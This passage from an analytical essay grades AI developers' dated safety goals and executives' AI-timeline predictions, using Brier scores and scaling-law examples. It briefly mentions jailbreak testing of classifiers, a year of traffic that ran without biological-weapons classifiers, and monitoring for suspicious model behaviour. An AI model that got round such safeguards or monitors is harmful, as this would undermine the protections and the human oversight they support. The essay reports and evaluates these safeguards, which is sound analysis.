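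That is a clear result for a safety goal, and it came almost three months early. One could still object that the reported test covered only biological weapons classifiers, and that beating the best submission on each question is not quite the same as matching the collective ability of hundreds of people. The bounty may also have been a fairly weak comparison. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, concluded that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).

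The secure research environment is the only goal whose deadline slipped. The project explores how Anthropic would work under extreme security, including on networks cut off from the internet. Its first phase was an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before this was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months so that the same people could work on a broader set of security improvements. It also said it had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic had said from the start that it might give the project lower priority, but outsiders can't tell whether it postponed the work for that reason or because it was running late.

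By the new deadline, the company had made the inventory and built prototypes to measure how much the precautions would slow its staff. It had not focused on corresponding physical security. The companion project produced a working prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This check would help reveal whether an intruder had tampered with the model.

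### The Constitution goal

Claude's Constitution is the document in which Anthropic sets out the character and principles it wants its models to have. Anthropic's goal was to keep the public text up to date and check a representative sample of its training data against it, which it had moderate confidence in doing. It also planned to assess whether its models behaved in line with the Constitution. It had moderate confidence in the parts of that assessment that involved interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and high confidence in the rest.

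In October, Anthropic reported that it had kept the Constitution public and up to date, assessed its models and used interpretability in all recent system cards. It had tested its alignment arguments with deliberately misaligned models, though "not as extensively as we had intended". It had also checked a sample of training data, but stopped routine checks because it had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It then retired the goal while it considered which goals are most useful for alignment.

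Anthropic had also reworded the goal in July. In February, it planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of any relevant internal update. Under the July wording, the 90 days start only when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it can also give the company more time, so a scorer should use the February wording.

On that wording, Anthropic probably missed the high-confidence part. It had promised to red-team its alignment arguments "thoroughly", but admitted in the same text that its exercises until then had been limited and that it would need more to meet that standard. The check on training data is harder to judge. Anthropic called the process "systematic" but did not specify how often it would run, and stopping an unproductive check may have been sensible.

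### A worked score

A Brier score is the average squared gap between probability and outcome, so calculating one requires converting Anthropic's stated confidence levels into numbers, such as 0.9 for "high confidence" and 0.7 for "moderate confidence". The Constitution goal can count as two forecasts, one at 0.9 for the high-confidence part and one at 0.7 for all the moderate-confidence parts together. The security launch, the data retention report and the red-teaming goal bring the total to five.

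If Anthropic met all five, the three forecasts at 0.9 have a squared error of 0.01 each and the two at 0.7 have a squared error of 0.09 each. The total is 0.21 and the average is 0.042. If Anthropic missed the high-confidence part of the Constitution goal, the squared error for that forecast is 0.81 instead of 0.01, and the average rises to 0.202.

| Ruling on the Constitution goal | Score for all five forecasts |
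|---|---|
| Both parts met | 0.042 |
| Only the moderate-confidence part missed | 0.122 |
| Only the high-confidence part missed | 0.202 |
| Both parts missed | 0.282 |

Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, and a perfect forecaster would score 0. A judge could rate Anthropic's forecasts as excellent, mediocre or worse than saying 50% every time, depending on how they read "thoroughly" and "systematic". If all five goals count as met, perfect forecasts would have improved Anthropic's score by only 0.042, whereas the ruling on the high-confidence part alone changes it by 0.16.

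The exact probabilities assigned to "high" and "moderate" confidence matter less. With 0.8 for high and 0.6 for moderate, the score would be 0.088 if Anthropic met everything and 0.208 if it missed the high-confidence part.

The score also leaves out the one deadline that slipped, because Anthropic gave no confidence for it. If the company had stated moderate confidence in finishing the first phase of the secure environment by May 15, the miss would have raised the best-case score from 0.042 to 0.117. A company could improve its record by stating its confidence only for goals it feels sure about, although there is no sign that Anthropic did this deliberately.

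Timing also makes the record look better, because a goal can be met before its deadline but usually can't be missed until the deadline arrives. Anthropic set three goals for January 1, 2027, and the score includes only the red-teaming goal, which it finished early. It would be fairer to wait until January and count all three together. Leaving out the red-teaming goal until then gives a score of 0.030 if Anthropic met the other four forecasts and 0.230 if it missed the high-confidence part of the Constitution goal.

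### Goals still open

On October 19, 2026, Anthropic listed five open goals:

- a policy proposal on giving independent evaluators deeper access to AI companies, due December 15, 2026
- a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products, due January 1, 2027
- central records of all critical AI development work, with AI searching them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models, due January 1, 2027
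- a policy framework for controlling the pace of AI development, due January 15, 2027
- a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements across the company, due July 1, 2027

None of these is classed as an alignment goal, because Anthropic retired its only one. The company still plans to keep the public Constitution up to date.

Some of the open goals will be much easier to score than others. Anyone can check whether a policy proposal appears by December 15. Anthropic will miss its goal for the framework on the pace of development only if it neither publishes a proposal nor explains why it decided not to. The security improvements will be harder to score, because outsiders would need the full list and an agreed meaning of "strong majority". Anthropic has also since added data centre security and platform security to that goal.

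In the Roadmap, Anthropic also thought it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. It expected to have accomplished most of its safety goals by then. In November, slightly before the earliest date it had mentioned, Anthropic announced that it had met the automated research threshold.

The Roadmap names six pieces of work that Anthropic expected to have largely finished by that point. As of the October update, it had completed the security projects, the policy roadmap and the internal red-teaming. It had partly met the alignment goal, and the attack investigations and central monitoring were still open. Three out of six is not "most", so whether the forecast was met again depends on the Constitution goal. Anthropic could also argue that its November announcement was based on models it expected to build,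 so the deadline had not yet arrived. This is still the forecast most worth scoring, because a safeguard finished on schedule does little good if the danger arrives before it.

### No numbers, no outside judge and few forecasts of harm

Anthropic could publish a percentage beside each goal with almost no extra work, because its staff evidently discussed how confident they were and could write "70%" as easily as "moderate confidence".

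Using an outside judge would take more effort, but Anthropic already works with organisations that could fill the role. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report. It published one review of the version it first received and another covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. A reviewer of the Roadmap could similarly rule on words such as "thoroughly" and inspect the internal report on data retention. Anthropic tells governments that "self-assessment is not enough" when developers evaluate the risks of their models. The same reasoning applies to developers' goals, though the stakes are lower.

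The goals concern Anthropic's own work rather than the harm that work is supposed to prevent, and this is the hardest gap to fill. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed in the August risk report that traffic from a human feedback vendor had run without the biological weapons classifiers for almost a year because it was labeled "internal use". This involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The red-teaming goal concerned how hard the classifiers are to fool, so Anthropic could meet it even if millions of conversations never passed through a classifier.

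Anthropic publishes some estimates of harm outside the Roadmap. Mowshowitz reports the company's estimates for a new biological weapon much worse than COVID-19: a 1–10% chance that a given group attempts one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. The report treats a total risk of 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate and cites others as low as 1 in 20,000. About ten such groups would produce that range. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of accidental release.

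Scoring won't settle that disagreement soon. If no such attack happens in ten years, a forecast of 1 in 50 would receive a penalty of 0.0004 and a forecast of 1 in 20,000 a penalty of almost zero. Both scores would be nearly perfect, although one estimate is 400 times the other. Forecasts of more frequent events would be more useful. The company could state the chance that the UK institute will break Anthropic's newest classifiers within a week of testing, or that the next risk report will disclose another large body of traffic that bypassed them. These forecasts could be scored within months, and they would test whether the company understands the weaknesses of its defences.

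The same report assesses the danger of misaligned behaviour only for existing models. Mowshowitz would have liked it to project the risks of future models and identify where safety work was falling behind, though he accepts that a 186-page report can't cover everything.

### Goals in place of binding commitments

Anthropic introduced the Roadmap in the same policy revision that dropped an earlier commitment to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, and critics judged it partly as a replacement for that commitment. In his review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the Roadmap a plan of action and not a set of commitments. He has no objection to aspirational goals alongside firm ones, but he thought no firm ones were left. He also argued that the safeguards planned for automated research deal mainly with theft and misuse and do little about AI systems that rapidly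 improve themselves.

Williams and Freund were more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They thought that concrete near-term goals make it easier to see whether Anthropic's plans are realistic. The older policy had promised stronger safeguards for future models without defining them in much detail. But they also complained that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and they suggested that it could at least commit to minimum staffing or funding for the Roadmap.

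Anthropic's main defence of public goals is that they force people to coordinate. Many of the goals require several departments with different managers to work together, and Anthropic hopes a public date will make this a priority. It points to its earlier success in building classifiers and other protections against weapons misuse, which it credits partly to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

That precedent is weaker than it looks, because under the old policy Anthropic had said it would not deploy certain models until those protections were in place. Missing a Roadmap goal leads only to an awkward log entry and a discussion in the next risk report. The Roadmap's results are consistent with Anthropic's theory, but nobody knows which goals it would have met without publishing deadlines, and it probably would have written the internal report anyway.

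Weak consequences do make it easier for a company to be honest. Williams and Freund note that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could have forced a pause. When Anthropic retired the Constitution goal, it could admit with almost no consequences that it had done less red-teaming than it intended. If the same shortfall had blocked a product launch, the company would have been under more pressure to find that its testing had been thorough enough. This makes nonbinding goals useful to people who want an accurate record, but a poor choice for people who want the red-teaming done.

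### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI set a much larger dated goal in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment work, announced a "Superalignment" team that aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning AI systems far smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike wrote that they were optimistic but could not guarantee success, and they gave no probability. As a rough test of success, they said a solution would have to convince the machine learning and safety research communities.

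The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20%.

The deadline is July 2027, so the goal has not formally failed, but OpenAI's newer plans suggest that it is behind schedule. The Superalignment team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then have many copies of it do much of the remaining work. OpenAI's current target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, eight months after the team's deadline for solving the alignment problem. The two kinds of researcher may not be equivalent, and an automated alignment researcher could arrive earlier,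 but the original plan required one early enough to finish the remaining work by July 2027.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a notice that withdrew the goal, changed its date or explained who took it over, so outsiders have to piece together what happened from resignations and news reports. An archive like Anthropic's would have helped. OpenAI could also have reported every quarter how much of the promised 20% of computing power the team had received, which could have given an early warning long before anyone could judge whether the team was solving alignment.

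### Dated promises at other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not seem to publish running lists of dated safety goals and outcomes, though they may well keep them internally. Their public promises with dates have mostly been about the safety frameworks themselves.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could check whether they had done so by looking for the documents. Google DeepMind had released its first framework a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta and Microsoft published theirs shortly before the deadline.

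xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and said it would release an updated version within three months. The new version came out in August 2025, about three months late. Whether xAI kept its original promise depends on whether a draft counts as a framework.

In May 2024, Google DeepMind also set a goal of fully implementing the first version of its framework by early 2025. In February 2025, it reported that it had built the framework into its process for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. Going by its own report, the company met the goal, but it had not defined "fully implemented" in a way that outsiders could check.

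## Public predictions by company leaders, checked against outcomes

Company leaders make many of their boldest predictions in interviews and on stage, where nobody asks them exactly what would count as the prediction coming true. Journalists, bloggers and independent researchers have checked a few of these predictions after the deadline, and they sometimes disagreed about whether the same statement had come true.

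### Ninety percent of the code

On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it, although programmers would still make the main design decisions. He gave no probability and didn't say whose code he meant. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, interprets "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months. From that he infers a roughly 65% chance that the prediction would come true by September 2025.

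In one of the first assessments, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20–25% of the code that made it into production. Rahul Sonwalkar, a startup founder quoted in the same column, would not have been surprised if AI wrote 90% of the code for the visible parts of websites and apps, but he put the share much lower for the systems behind them. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* also judged that the forecast had failed. It cited Google, where AI had generated over 25% of the code by late 2024, and Microsoft, where chief executive Satya Nadella guessed 20–30% in April 2025. Those figures were already several months old, and ITPro acknowledged that measuring the share across whole industries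 would be extremely difficult.

Amodei disagreed. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies Anthropic worked with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, and Amodei replied that it was true of many teams but not uniformly. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reflected only the first answer in its headline, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

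Greenblatt checked the claim that month, using Amodei's statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. He concluded that the answer depended heavily on whether to count only code merged into a shared codebase or also single-use scripts.

| Whose code, and what counts | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Verdict on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| All developers, code in production | 20–25%, by Claude's estimate | Clear miss |
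| All of Anthropic, merged lines | About 50% | Miss |
| All of Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Too uncertain to call |
| A minority of Anthropic teams, merged lines | About 90% | Met |

Greenblatt judged the prediction by Anthropic's code alone, which he thought was charitable, and still ruled it a miss. He guessed that the milestone would take nine to fifteen months instead of three to six. If Amodei's probability was 65%, his Brier penalty is 0.42. Greenblatt had expected the prediction to fail, and he estimated that a full forecast of his own would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning he would have put slightly more than twice as much probability on what happened. But he didn't publish such a forecast in advance, so nobody can check this.

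Amodei's prediction looked more accurate a year after he made it. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), the blogger John Gruber wrote that AI might well be generating 90% or more of the lines of code written on March 13, 2026. But he objected that the total amount of code had grown. If programmers still write 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines for apps that nobody would otherwise have built, AI's share is 90%, although it has not taken over any of the programmers' work. Greenblatt had made a similar point about productivity, guessing that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

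The twelve-month part of Amodei's prediction also has some support. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for over two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). Cherny is not a typical programmer, but Amodei had only said "may". Overall, Amodei's prediction seems to have been several months too early, which is a smaller error than Claude's F suggests.

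Greenblatt was more concerned about the words "absolutely true" than about the missed prediction. He asked Anthropic to publish the share in an official document, such as the system card that accompanies a new model, and to explain what it counts. He trusts specific claims in system cards because the company has more ways to catch errors there than in an interview.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

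Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 has not yet reached its deadline. In a Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt set that deadline at July 2027 and put the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6%.

Greenblatt's main reason was a trend in METR's measurements of how long the software tasks AI can complete would take a human. The trend pointed to AI completing 16-hour tasks with 50% reliability and three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Greenblatt expected AI to do worse on ordinary work inside a company, which is harder to check than METR's tasks. He also thought that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, and that powerful AI might come one to four years after AI had fully automated engineering. He had some sympathy for the counterargument that AI could barely do this kind of work eighteen months earlier.

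Anthropic had not published predictions for the months in between, apart from Amodei's remarks about code, so Greenblatt wrote some on its behalf. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and powerful AI arrives around September 2027. He judged that by October 2025 the real world was about four months behind the scenario. It therefore had 27 months of the scenario left to get through and, if Anthropic was right, about 17 months to do it in. Greenblatt shortened everything to about 60% of its original length, which gave these steps:

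| Date | What should have happened if Anthropic is right |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI completes most day-long engineering tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast, and AI completes most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast, and AI completes most tasks that take many months |
| October–November 2026 | AI usually completes huge, easily checked projects, such as rewriting a major compiler from scratch |
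| December 2026 | AI fully automates research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI fully automates AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than this. He forecast that December 2026 would look roughly like the March 2026 row.

### The steps compared with December 2026

OpenAI published some of the best evidence in November 2026. In October, its agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Under Anthropic's timeline, AI would complete most tasks lasting many months by September. The results look slightly worse than even Greenblatt's slower forecast, in which AI would typically manage tasks of nearly a day by the end of the year.

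Success rates within these averages also varied widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

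The gap is much wider at higher reliability. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Greenblatt's September step had AI completing 90% of tasks that take a few weeks. If "a few weeks" means three 40-hour weeks, those tasks are 450 times as long as the 16-minute tasks at OpenAI.

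These figures are an imperfect test of the timeline. They come from OpenAI and Google, while the prediction came from Anthropic, which has not released comparable data. They also cover tasks that researchers chose to delegate, whereas Greenblatt's steps concern a random sample of engineering work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. Those changes could also have hidden some improvement, if researchers delegated harder tasks as the agents got better.

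Other evidence suggests Greenblatt was too sceptical about the pace. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours at 80% reliability on METR's own tasks in early 2026, while the trend had pointed to three hours in December. AIs also managed the huge, easily checked projects earlier than Greenblatt expected. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%.

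By the middle of the year, estimates of how much AI speeds up staff were near or above the March step. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI speeds up coding by a factor of about 2. It also cites an April survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4, and a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7 for all AI research labour, a broader category than engineering. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, Anthropic staff using its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These self-ratings are far above the September step, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because they came from quick Slack polls and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

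METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is stronger evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. However, the earlier period METR used for comparison may have been unusually slow. METR believes AI caused most of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, but the cause is disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

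Comparisons with the *AI 2027* scenario also conflict. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and Anthropic's date required about 1.6 times the scenario's pace. After METR's November report, Mowshowitz thought the acceleration was several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence for Anthropic's prediction. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems, and The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. This question about the equations of fluid flow had been open for about nine decades and is one of seven that carry a million-dollar Millennium Prize. Yet OpenAI's agents still failed at three-quarters of the tasks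 that involved writing code to serve models. Anthropic's announcement specified Nobel-level ability in most disciplines, and it's hard to say how to weigh the Navier–Stokes result against failures at routine engineering.

The December step does not appear to have happened. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He said METR also thought development could accelerate further by default. According to Infobae, the OpenAI researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

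Anthropic's prediction therefore still looks more likely than not to fail, but Greenblatt's arguments about the pace have held up less well than his conclusion. Seven months remain, and unreleased models could change this assessment.

It was never clear how many people at Anthropic shared the expectation. In November 2025, Greenblatt knew of only two people there with timelines this short, Amodei and Jack Clark. One reader of Redwood Research's essay suspected that the date was a slightly outdated company position that nobody had officially withdrawn.

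### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced its two research milestones in a livestream on October 28, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company planned to have AI research interns by September 2026 that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" using a lot of computing power. He called the dates internal goals and warned that they might be quite wrong. Sam Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level assistant by then, and said the company had missed its goals "miserably before".

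OpenAI declared the intern goal met on September 6, 2026. It had partly defined the goal in public before it announced the result, but not when it set the date:

| Date | Definition |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | An intern that meaningfully accelerates OpenAI's researchers |
| March 2026 | A system that can take on tasks that would occupy a person for a few days |
| September 2026 | A system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |

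Pachocki gave the March version in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, so OpenAI could not have invented the "few days" after seeing the results. But OpenAI added "well-defined" and "under human direction" to the definition only when it declared success, and both phrases make the goal easier to meet. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published the grade.

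None of the three versions includes a success rate, and whether OpenAI met the goal depends on what rate is required. OpenAI's published figures only cover tasks of up to eight hours, and in October agents completed eight-hour tasks without help 35% of the time. The rate for tasks of several days is presumably lower. OpenAI has probably met the goal if "can carry out" means that the system sometimes succeeds, but probably not if it means succeeding more often than not without help. The goal allows for human direction, so success with some help should count too, but OpenAI would have to say how much.

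The evidence is better for the vague goal of October 2025. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. Noam Brown, a senior researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. All these people work for OpenAI and may be biased, but the agents are very likely speeding up their work at least a little.

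Altman's cautious wording could hurt his score if someone graded the prediction. If "plausible" means 25%, the Brier penalty for an event that happened is 0.56, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. If it means 75%, the penalty is 0.06. Without a stated probability, Altman could claim credit if the prediction came true or cite his warnings if it failed.

The livestream also shows how much a claim about task length depends on the tasks. Pachocki said current models could already handle tasks of about five hours, citing their results in programming competitions. A year later, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them.

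OpenAI's next target date is March 2028, for an automated AI researcher. The company was "making strong progress" in September 2026, but its definition of the researcher has already changed. In October 2025, Pachocki spoke of a "fully automated AI researcher" that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. In the March 2026 interview, the goal was a system of many agents that could tackle complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, and even economics and politics. By September, OpenAI was describing a researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions with less human input. OpenAI has about 15 months left to choose one of these definitions and publish a test for it.

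### Jack Clark's 60%

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. It is unusual for a company leader to give a number. In the accompanying interview, he called it "more likely than not" that by then someone could tell an AI system to make a better version of itself, and it would do so completely autonomously.

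Clark's prediction could come true under one wording but not the other. An AI system might run the whole training process for its successor using a recipe people had designed, which would fit "fully training" but probably not "completely autonomously". The interview version is also about what a system could do if asked, so it might be true without anyone demonstrating it if safety rules stopped companies from asking. A judge would have to decide how much better the successor must be, and whether people may choose the computing budget.

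The plus sign also matters, because if the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 60% has a penalty of 0.36 and a forecast of 90% has a penalty of 0.81.

Clark's number also helps interpret Anthropic's older prediction. On Greenblatt's reading, powerful AI can automate AI research, so it should not arrive before a system that can build its own successor. If such a system has the same chance of arriving each month, given that it hasn't arrived yet, a 60% chance by the end of 2028 implies only about 33% by July 2027. Either Clark had become less optimistic since Anthropic wrote "we expect", or the company never meant a probability above 50% by that phrase, or Clark's plus sign meant well above 60%. A 90% chance by the end of 2028 would imply 63% by July 2027.

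In April, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research by the same date at a bit below 30%. His estimate is a useful comparison because it covers nearly the same event as Clark's. If both events happen, the penalty is 0.16 for Clark's 60% forecast and 0.49 for Greenblatt's, rounded to 30%. If neither happens, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.09. Few other predictions by an AI company leader can be compared this directly, though one result wouldn't prove that either man was the better forecaster.

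### Older predictions from other companies

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has one of the longest records. In a 2011 interview, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. It had not arrived by 2018, so his 10% forecast has a squared error of only 0.01, where 0 is perfect. In October 2023 he still gave about 50% for 2028. His estimate had hardly changed in twelve years, while many other researchers had brought theirs forward by decades.

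Legg also made an intermediate prediction in December 2011. He expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. No system clearly fitted that description by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, in May 2022, could caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound. Legg was probably a few years too early, but he correctly predicted that one system would learn such different skills. He gave both the intermediate date and the probabilities years before most of the industry took human-level AI seriously.

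Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has been less consistent. In April 2024, he expected AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years". In January 2026, he thought it might come by the end of that year, and would come no later than 2027. The 2025 date was wrong on any ordinary reading. The later dates are harder to judge, because AI can now solve a famous mathematical problem but still fail at engineering work that would take a person an afternoon.

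Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, tried to make one of Musk's earlier predictions testable. When Musk said in 2022 that he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence hadn't arrived by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000. He proposed five tests, including cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if AI passed at least three. Musk doesn't appear to have accepted, but anyone can still use the tests to judge his prediction in 2029.

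Mark Zuckerberg predicted in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would probably have AI that could work as a mid-level engineer that year. By December, engineers such as Cherny had stopped writing code by hand, which supports his prediction. But in March 2026 OpenAI's agents could complete only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, a rate too low for a human engineer to keep the job. The prediction had probably not come true by the end of 2025, unless "mid-level engineer" means someone who works under constant supervision.

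In spring 2025, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said he expected AI to generate 95% of code within five years. This is almost the same milestone as Amodei's, but Scott allowed ten times as long to reach it, which made his prediction much safer. If Gruber's guess about March 2026 was anywhere near right, Amodei was much closer on timing. Scott will still probably be marked correct and Amodei wrong, because a prediction that something will happen "within five years" is also true if it happens in one.

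### Which predictions get a verdict

The Information, ITPro, Redwood Research and the blogger Gruber, among others, assessed Amodei's coding forecast. Gruber had put it on his calendar a year ahead because he suspected it would "make for a laugh". Predictions chosen for that reason are a biased sample of leaders' forecasts.

Selective coverage can make a perfectly calibrated forecaster look very overconfident. Suppose a chief executive makes 100 predictions, each with a stated chance of 70%, and exactly 70 come true. If commentators write about half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, the public sees 15 failures and 7 successes, an apparent success rate of 32%. The company can create the opposite impression by mentioning only the successes.

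Predictions that prove too cautious seem especially likely to escape notice. In November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make modest discoveries by 2026 and more significant ones by 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice*. An OpenAI model then solved the Navier–Stokes problem about two years early. This large underestimate seems to have attracted much less comment than Amodei's forecast, which was too optimistic by a few months.

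A company could correct some of this by reviewing its leaders' old predictions. No leading developer is known for publishing a review that judges each prediction, though one may exist without being widely noticed, and companies may keep private lists. OpenAI's September report comes closest, but it gives a verdict on only one goal, which the company thinks it met. Anthropic's public log covers the company's safety goals but not what Amodei and Clark say in interviews.

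An outside group could do better without any company's permission. It could collect every dated prediction that leaders made in public over three months, write resolution criteria before any came due, and grade them all. Most would probably concern product launches and data centres, but these would come due quickly and give the group far more to score than further debate over the prediction that AI would write 90% of code.

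## Technical predictions of model performance and behaviour

Researchers at AI companies also make forecasts, which get much less attention than their chief executives' predictions. Before a large training run finishes, they use small models to predict how well the large one will perform, and before a release they estimate how often the model will misbehave. The company can usually check these forecasts within months against its own measurements. Some developers have published the forecasts together with the results, including a few embarrassing misses.

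### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how badly it does this, so lower is better. Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power, and researchers call a formula for this relationship a scaling law. OpenAI used this one for GPT-4:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here *C* is the computing power used in training and *c* is the loss that no amount of computing power can remove. Researchers estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from small models, and *b* is negative because loss falls as *C* grows.

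Suppose a company trains three small models and gets the first three losses in this invented table. The losses fit a curve with a floor of 1, *a* = 2 and *b* = −0.1, so each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 21% of the loss above the floor. The company can then use the curve to predict the loss of a model trained with 10,000 times as much computing power as the largest of the three.

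| Computing power | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 2.26 |
| 1,000,000 (predicted) | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Nobody can observe the floor directly. A floor of 1.2 fits the three small models almost as well, and gives a predicted loss of 1.57 for the large one. On the first curve, reaching a loss of 1.57 takes less than a third of the computing power needed to reach 1.50. A small error in predicted loss can therefore mean a large error in predicting what the extra money will buy.

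### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

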